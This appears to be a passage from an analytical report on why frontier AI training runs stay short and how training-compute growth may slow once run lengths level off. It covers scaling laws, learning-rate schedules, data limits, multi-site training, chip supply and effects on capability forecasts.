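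At least one developer has since described a choice much like the one in the model. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on newly available B300s, which were about twice as fast as Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, was concerned about the release date rather than compute per dollar. He told VentureBeat that Hopper chips would probably have stretched the run to 60 to 90 days, by which time the field would have moved on to newer models.

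### What a longer run buys on a fixed cluster

When compute is the limiting factor, more training nearly always helps, though each extra month helps less than the one before. Google's guide *Determine the number of steps for each training run* describes the best training time in that case as "as long as you can afford".

Some of a language model's loss comes from the unpredictability of text itself, and no amount of training can remove it. The remainder is the reducible loss. Suppose that it falls with effective compute C as

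reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.15).

The exponent of 0.15 is illustrative. It is larger than the 0.05 of Kaplan and colleagues, which applies to the total loss rather than the reducible loss. On a fixed cluster, compute is proportional to run length, so doubling the length cuts the reducible loss by about 10 percent (2^(−0.15) ≈ 0.90). That 10 percent cut takes one extra month for a one-month run and six extra months for a six-month run.

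| Run length | Reducible loss compared with a three-month run | Rate of improvement at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 118% | 15% per month |
| 3 months | 100% | 5% per month |
| 6 months | 90% | 2.5% per month |
| 9 months | 85% | 1.7% per month |
| 12 months | 81% | 1.2% per month |

Shortening a run therefore raises its loss only slightly. A 90-day run has about two-thirds of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run with the same budget and finishing date. Its reducible loss is about 6 percent higher, since (2/3)^(−0.15) ≈ 1.06.

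The power law assumes that the developer can choose a larger model for a longer run. But once a run has started, the number of parameters is fixed and extra time only adds data. DeepMind's Chinchilla law lets us estimate how much this matters. It splits the reducible loss into a part that falls with the number of parameters W as W^(−0.34) and a part that falls with the number of tokens D as D^(−0.28).

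When model size and training tokens are optimally balanced for a given amount of compute, about 55 percent of the reducible loss depends on the number of tokens. Doubling the tokens multiplies that part by 0.82, so the reducible loss falls by 0.55 × 0.18 ≈ 10 percent, almost as much as if some of the extra compute could go into a larger model. Extending the run further reduces the loss by less, because the part that depends on parameters stays the same however long training lasts.

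Developers now often train models on far more data than this balance requires, which reduces the gain from adding more. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 under the Chinchilla law. At that ratio, doubling the tokens would lower the reducible loss by only about 7 percent. This estimate is rough because DeepMind fitted the law to different models and data.

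### Data and learning-rate schedules

A longer run also needs more text. The example cluster of 100,000 chips processes 52 trillion tokens in 90 days when it trains a dense model with one trillion parameters. Training the same model for 8.6 months would need about 150 trillion tokens. A developer who planned for the longer run from the start could instead train a larger model, which would need about 89 trillion tokens at the same number of tokens per parameter.

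Either figure is far more than recent open models have used. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, of which Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion. For this mixture, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rewriting web pages. A developer without enough new text can repeat what it has, but repetition adds less than fresh data. Min found that repetition works best with smaller batches, which make it harder to use many chips.

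The order of the data also matters, because a developer who plans to finish on the best data has to know roughly when the run will end. Arcee AI divided its training mixture into three phases, with more mathematics, code and high-quality text in the later ones.

The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, creates a similar problem. Developers lower it towards the end of training so that the parameters can settle. In a common schedule, the rate follows a cosine curve that begins falling soon after the start and reaches its minimum at a planned final step. The rate is still too high if the developer stops early, and if training continues past the planned end, the steps are too small to teach the model much unless the developer raises the rate again.

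Newer learning-rate schedules let developers postpone deciding how long to train. They hold the learning rate steady for most of the run and lower it only in a separate final phase. Developers can save a checkpoint before that phase, finish one version of the model from it, and later return to the same checkpoint to train for longer. Arcee AI published such a checkpoint of Trinity Large, taken after 10 trillion tokens.

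How far the learning rate falls also affects the next stage of training. Sirovatka and colleagues lowered Trinity Large's rate to a tenth of its peak, which let them continue directly into long-context training. They had lowered it to zero for two smaller models in the same family, so they had to raise it again before that stage.

Flexible schedules let a developer end a run when a release becomes urgent or extend it when chips are available, though starting later still has an advantage. Developers can also improve a run partway through. Arcee AI did not want to wait for its next model to use a new way of mixing documents, so it introduced the method before the third phase of Trinity Large's training. The method made training steadier, and a software upgrade late in the run made it about 5 percent faster.

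### Flattening returns in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, performance can approach a ceiling instead of continuing to follow a power law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance rises with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (C½ ÷ C)^B)

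Here C is the compute spent so far, C½ is the compute that gives half the maximum gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run achieves 50 percent of the maximum gain at C½, 67 percent at twice that compute, 80 percent at four times and 89 percent at eight times.

Some choices of method raised the performance ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. With a stable method, the early part of the performance curve predicted the later part well, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A developer can therefore estimate partway through a run how much the remaining weeks would improve performance. The ceiling applies to a particular method and set of tasks, so harder tasks or a better base model may allow further gains.

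OpenAI's reasoning models suggest that further gains can require much more training. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. On the company's charts, this improved results by roughly as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens per answer.

Developers sometimes stop a run while the model is still improving. The final reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think took about five days, including at least one lost to stability problems. After releasing the model, the Allen Institute continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, performed better. The extension lasted nearly half as long as the initial pre-training but used only about 12 percent as many GPU-hours.

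### The cost of a late release

While a run continues, competitors keep improving. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows 15x a year, or about 25 percent a month, from 5x growth in training compute and 3x algorithmic progress. If a developer with a fixed cluster and fixed algorithms extends a run from three months to four, its effective compute rises by 33 percent, so it gains on the frontier. Extending a run from six months to seven adds only 17 percent, so the developer falls behind.

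For a developer who starts today and wants the strongest model relative to its competitors on the day of release, the best length is

1 ÷ ln 15 = 0.37 years,

or 4.4 months. A 90-day run achieves 93 percent of the best relative effective compute, and an 8.6-month run achieves 76 percent. The calculation treats the whole industry's growth as a cost of delay, so it gives a shorter length than a model that counts only better hardware and algorithms. A developer who can add chips during the run has less reason to stop at 4.4 months. Still, the result is closer to the observed three months than the 8.6-month limit is, and the reasoning matches Sevilla's description of what developers weigh.

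Since January 2026, the most capable models with downloadable weights have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, a leading company that delayed a release by four months could lose its whole lead over downloadable models.

New models also appear often. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, followed by GPT-5.5, and by 16 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was leading Epoch AI's capability index. These three releases were less than seven months apart on average, not counting smaller updates.

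Arcee AI worked under similar pressure on a much smaller budget. While Trinity Large was still training, the company announced in *The Trinity Manifesto* that the model would arrive in January 2026. The first few attempts had failed because the model came to rely on too few of its experts. With little time left, the team made six changes at once and never found out which had solved the problem. Pre-training then took most of the time available on the cluster, so the company cut post-training short and called the result a preview.

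Developers may keep runs short for reasons other than competition. One reader of Sevilla and colleagues' analysis thought runs were short mainly because researchers had incentives to publish and had not yet settled on the best model designs. A developer who expects to replace a design soon has less reason to spend many months training it.

A developer can build several releases on one pre-trained model, so frequent releases do not prove that pre-training runs are short. The Decoder reports that Arcee AI's later reasoning model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, uses the base model from the same 33-day run. LongCat-Flash-Exp, described in *Efficient Context Scaling with LongCat ZigZag Attention* (2025), also needed no new pre-training. Its developers made it by giving LongCat-Flash another 540 billion tokens of long-context training, less than 3 percent of the original 20 trillion, and then light post-training.

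A company with enough chips can also overlap its runs. If it starts a nine-month run every three months, each on a separate cluster, it can release a newly pre-trained model every quarter once the first run has finished.

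## Training compute growth once runs stop getting longer

If frontier training runs keep lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will reach the 8.6-month limit in about May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI calculated this interval by repeatedly drawing random values for the run-length trend and the limit, then working out when runs would reach the limit in each case.

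Even if run length keeps growing 1.4x a year, uncertainty about the limit shifts the date when runs reach it by more than two years. Runs would have reached a limit of 6.1 months in May 2026 and would reach one of 14.2 months in November 2028. For a developer that already owns its chips and waits only for better algorithms, the limit is 10.9 months, which runs would reach in January 2028. If algorithms now improve 9x a year, the limit is 4.8 months, and runs would have reached it in 2025.

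Few later data are available to check the estimate. If run length follows the trend and reaches the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, it would have been about 123 days in February 2025. xAI published Grok 3 that month after a 90-day run, which is below the trend. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that its training lasted 90 to 165 days, so it could be on the trend. Growth of 1.4x a year from Grok 3's 90 days would reach the limit in about April 2028. Developers have not published the length of any comparable run since February 2025, so the trend may already have ended without outsiders noticing.

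Run length could also level off gradually. In a white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI expects growth in run length to slow to between 10 and 20 percent a year through 2030, because short development cycles are an advantage when AI is progressing fast. Starting from Grok 3's 90 days, runs would reach 8.6 months at the end of 2030 if they lengthened by 20 percent a year, or in 2036 if they lengthened by 10 percent. If run length levelled off gradually, growth in training compute would start to slow before runs reached the limit.

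### The size of the slowdown

If training compute has grown 5x a year and run length has grown 1.4x a year, the other factors in training compute have together grown about 3.6x a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Training compute would therefore grow about 3.6x a year if runs stopped getting longer and the other factors kept growing at the same rate.

| Growth in run length | Growth in training compute | Shortfall after 3 years | Shortfall after 5 years |
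|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x a year | 5.0x a year | None | None |
| 1.2x | 4.3x | 1.6 times lower | 2.2 times lower |
| 1.1x | 3.9x | 2.1 times lower | 3.3 times lower |
| None | 3.6x | 2.7 times lower | 5.4 times lower |

If run length stayed flat, developers would be about nine and a half months late in reaching the compute expected after three years. If algorithms still improved 3x a year, growth in effective compute would slow proportionally less than growth in training compute, from 15x a year to about 11x.

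To keep training compute growing 5x a year, developers would have to add chips faster. If each chip's speed grows 1.41x a year and utilisation stays the same, the number of chips in the largest run must grow 5 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 3.5x a year, up from 2.5x when runs were also getting longer. Starting from the example cluster of 100,000 chips, a developer would need about 4.5 million after three years instead of 1.6 million. If shorter number formats bring the growth in speed to 1.65x a year, as they did in company clusters until 2025, the number of chips must grow 3.0x a year.

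Better utilisation could make up for part of the growth lost when runs stop getting longer, but only as a one-time gain. An increase from 40 to 55 percent would replace about one year of growth in run length.

### Larger clusters

The capacity of the largest data centre has recently grown 3.3x a year, which is almost enough to support training compute growth of 3.6x a year, but not 5x.

The next known record for the largest site would represent slower growth. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, 14 months later. That is about 2.2x growth a year. At 3.6x a year, the record would reach 6.6 million by then, and at 5x it would reach 9.8 million. However, another site may overtake Hyperion.

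The largest clusters used to have several times the capacity that the largest runs needed, but that margin may have shrunk. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. If training compute grows 5x a year, the largest run of November 2026 would take about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nearly all that Colossus 2 could deliver in 90 days of 16-bit training at 40 percent utilisation. Training in 8-bit would increase the compute available, but several companies share the site.

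Shorter runs also need more electrical power for the same compute. Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster needed 27 megawatts, and scaled the run up by a factor of 5,000, which would take 135 gigawatts with no other changes. It then assumed chips four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers that doubled efficiency again, and runs three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Without the longer runs, it would be 17 gigawatts, far more than the 1 to 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI considered likely for a single campus.

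### Training across several sites

Developers can use more chips than one site can hold by spreading a training run across several sites. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes synchronous training on multiple groups of 8,960 TPUs "distributed across multiple datacenters". The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, but about 4.5 percent of the steps were repeats made while debugging the model, so roughly 89 percent of the time went into steps that advanced the training. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but each delayed it by only tens of seconds because the rest of the system carried on without the failed part.

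The report does not give the distance between the data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes them as nearby buildings, so Gemini 2.5 is good evidence for training across buildings but not across regions.

The evidence for GPT-4.5 is weaker. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to use "multicluster training". But several clusters can be on one campus, and Epoch AI based its estimate of the GPT-4.5 cluster on a single Microsoft location in Goodyear, Arizona.

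Microsoft has since connected sites over a much longer distance. According to GeekWire, a fibre-optic network links its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a system that assigns different kinds of work, including pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, to different sites. Neither description establishes that Microsoft or a customer has pre-trained a leading model across the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites.

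Epoch AI calculated whether long distances between data centres would slow a much larger training run. It assumed 23 data centres beside existing US gas power plants, drawing 10 gigawatts in total and joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. Over 100 days, they would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The sites would use data parallelism and combine their gradients after every batch. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, and sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers at 6 × 10^15 bits per second takes another 192 milliseconds. The exchange therefore adds less than 5 percent to each step, even if the chips do no other work during it. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building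 the data centres.

The result depends on the large batch, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments. The rule of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of only about 280 million tokens for training on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each step would then take 1.2 seconds, and the same exchange would add as much as 18 percent to that time. Developers could reduce this delay by adding bandwidth or by computing during the exchange.

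Sites can also train separately for many steps before combining their results, which needs far less communication but can harm the model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) tested this on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model finished with a perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training at one site. That corresponds to a 6 percent higher loss, which would take about 3.3 times the compute to recover under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. The system had to combine different types of chips with separate job queues, so a company with matched sites and dedicated links could probably do better.

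Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because a network of sites has more points of failure and needs permits in many places. It thinks they will split training runs across sites when the runs need more than 10 gigawatts. The distance between sites is therefore unlikely to stop training compute from growing, but a developer still needs enough chips to fill the sites.

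### A larger share of the chips

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. The total computing power of all AI chips in use grew faster, about 3x in 2025, but its growth will fall towards 2.5x a year if sales keep growing at that rate.

A run whose compute grows faster than the supply of chips takes up a larger share of them each year, assuming its length and utilisation stay the same. The time until it needs them all is

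years = ln(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(growth of the run ÷ growth of capacity).

For a run that starts with a tenth of capacity and grows 3.6x a year while capacity grows 2.5x, this is about 6.5 years.

| Starting share of capacity | Years until the run needs all of it, at 3.6x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Once runs stop getting longer, training compute could grow only as fast as chip capacity. After three years of growth at 2.5x a year, it would be one-eighth of what the 5x trend would have produced.

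Developers appear to have plenty of room to raise the share of research compute that goes to final training runs, because most of it goes to other work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu put the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, using documents from the two Chinese companies' stock market listings. Final runs probably made up a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

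There is less room to enlarge a training run than these percentages suggest, because a run uses many chips for a short time. A 90-day run that takes 10 percent of a year's chip-hours occupies 41 percent of the chips during the run, if their number stays constant. GPT-4.5 trained on an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later, which implies roughly 200,000 in mid-2024. GPT-4.5 would then have occupied 20 to 50 percent of OpenAI's chips. Using every chip would have made the run only two to five times as large, and any further increase in its share of the year's chip-hours would have required training for longer.

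Developers also have reasons not to raise the share of their compute used for final training runs. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI was on course to spend $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to market pressure, since scaling up GPT-5's training would have taken more time.

A leading company can also obtain a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and the company held 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. A company growing at that rate can increase the compute of its largest run 3.6x a year without taking chips from its other work. To reach 5x a year, it would have to increase the run's share of its chips 1.25x a year, which would raise that share from 50 to 100 percent in about three years.

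OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15 to 20 percent of world capacity. If they started with 20 percent and grew 4x a year while the world total grew 3x, they would need all of it after 5.6 years, or after 3.4 years if the world total grew only 2.5x. Their growth would have to slow earlier, because other companies would still want chips.

### Lead times

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. Investors do not know what a much larger model will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and see the returns before paying for the next step. As the steps grow, those returns take longer to arrive.

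| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

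The lead time rises by four to five years as the value of the compute increases ten-thousandfold, from $30 million to $300 billion. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The argument applies to all of a company's chips, not directly to its largest run. Epoch AI thought developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for one or two more years by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would last until 2026 or 2027, about when run length is expected to reach its limit, so growth from both sources could slow at the same time.

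Epoch AI also considered objections. Investors might not have to wait for a release if better benchmarks could predict a model's economic value. Construction can be much faster than usual, as when xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Governments could pay to speed up projects, and robots might eventually do some of the building. Epoch AI accepted that each tenfold increase might add only four months, but still expected a slowdown.

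The data from 2026 support the estimated construction times better than the predicted slowdown. Epoch AI's dashboard gives about 2.1 years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, at the short end of the range in the table. But Hyperion is ahead of Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of late 2029 or 2030, and Epoch AI now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

Spending has accelerated too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic avoided construction delays by agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Such deals let one developer's compute grow faster than the industry's, but only while others have capacity to rent out. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had already risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

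The industry as a whole is growing more slowly than its leading developers. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer take capacity from others, their compute can grow 4x a year only if the supply of new chips does too. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

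### What slower growth means for capability forecasts

Older forecasts of training compute could still hold if growth slows. Starting from Grok 4, growth of 3.6x a year would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2030, in line with Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, which assumed growth of 4x a year from a smaller starting point. Growth of 5x a year would reach that scale in spring 2029, while growth of 2.5x a year, matching growth in the supply of chips, would take until early 2032.

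*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect what AI systems can do. It uses METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take people. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability means a system succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person a month. From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months.

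In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as developers spend more compute on experiments. The growth rate of the horizon is then

γ × (growth rate of training compute + r × growth rate of experimental compute).

Here γ is the effect of effective compute on the horizon, and r is the effect of experimental compute on algorithms. If the logarithms of both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon.

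Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's September 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

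A limit on run length is a milder change because it doesn't necessarily reduce the compute available for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r. The table applies this estimate to the cases discussed here, assuming that both kinds of compute grew 5x a year in the past.

| Training compute | Experimental compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 5x a year | 7 months |
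| 3.6x | 5x | 7.8 months |
| 3.6x | 3.6x | 8.8 months |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 12.3 months |

If only the final runs slow down, the horizon takes about 12 percent longer to double. A chip shortage would have a much larger effect because it would also slow experiments.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but use much the same methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. When the forecast includes this flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

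The model also assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. Including human researchers' labour in the model changes little, since halving the growth rate of compute would still cut the horizon's growth rate by about 45 percent. Automated researchers could change the result much more, but the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without more chips. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up, probably because of AI-assisted research, suggests that labour matters more than the model assumes, in which case the forecast delays are too long.

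### Whether faster growth would pay

Developers might accept slower growth in training compute if keeping up the earlier pace would cost more than it earned. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company that is the only seller of a language model and chooses the model's size, its training data and how much output to sell. A better model sells for a higher price but costs more to train, and a larger one costs more to run.

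The result depends on how much customers value further improvements, which Hao and Merrill represent with a parameter γ (unrelated to the γ above). The price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality at γ = −1, but only with the logarithm of quality at γ = 0. With hardware efficiency growing 1.37x a year and algorithms improving 3x, they calculate that the most profitable growth rate is at most 7.59x a year for γ = −1 and 4.11x for γ = 0. They find that the observed 5x would be profitable only if γ were about −0.77 or lower, meaning that the value of extra quality barely diminishes.

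However, the model's limits apply to growth in dollar spending, whereas the 5x figure is for growth in operations. Training costs have grown about 3.5x a year, which moves the break-even value to about −0.6. This growth is below the 4.11x limit for γ = 0, but that limit is loose, because the formula for other values of γ gives only about 1.4x when γ is close to zero. If training compute grew 3.6x a year, spending would grow 2.6x and the break-even value would be about −0.4, so slower growth would be profitable under a wider range of assumptions about customers.

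The model leaves out competition, which could push companies to spend more than a monopolist would. It also does not account for the possibility that better AI models speed up research. If hardware stopped improving, the limits would fall to 3x for γ = 0 and 4.66x for γ = −1, both below the current 5x.

A shortage of data would also constrain growth. According to Lockwood, OpenAI's team described some aspects of training as "much more data bound" from GPT-4.5 onwards. In Hao and Merrill's model, a company with a fixed amount of data has no reason to enlarge its model when chips get cheaper, so it spends less on training. The most profitable amount of training compute then grows roughly with the square of the data. The supply of useful data would have to grow about 1.9x a year to justify compute growth of 3.6x a year, and about 2.2x to justify 5x.
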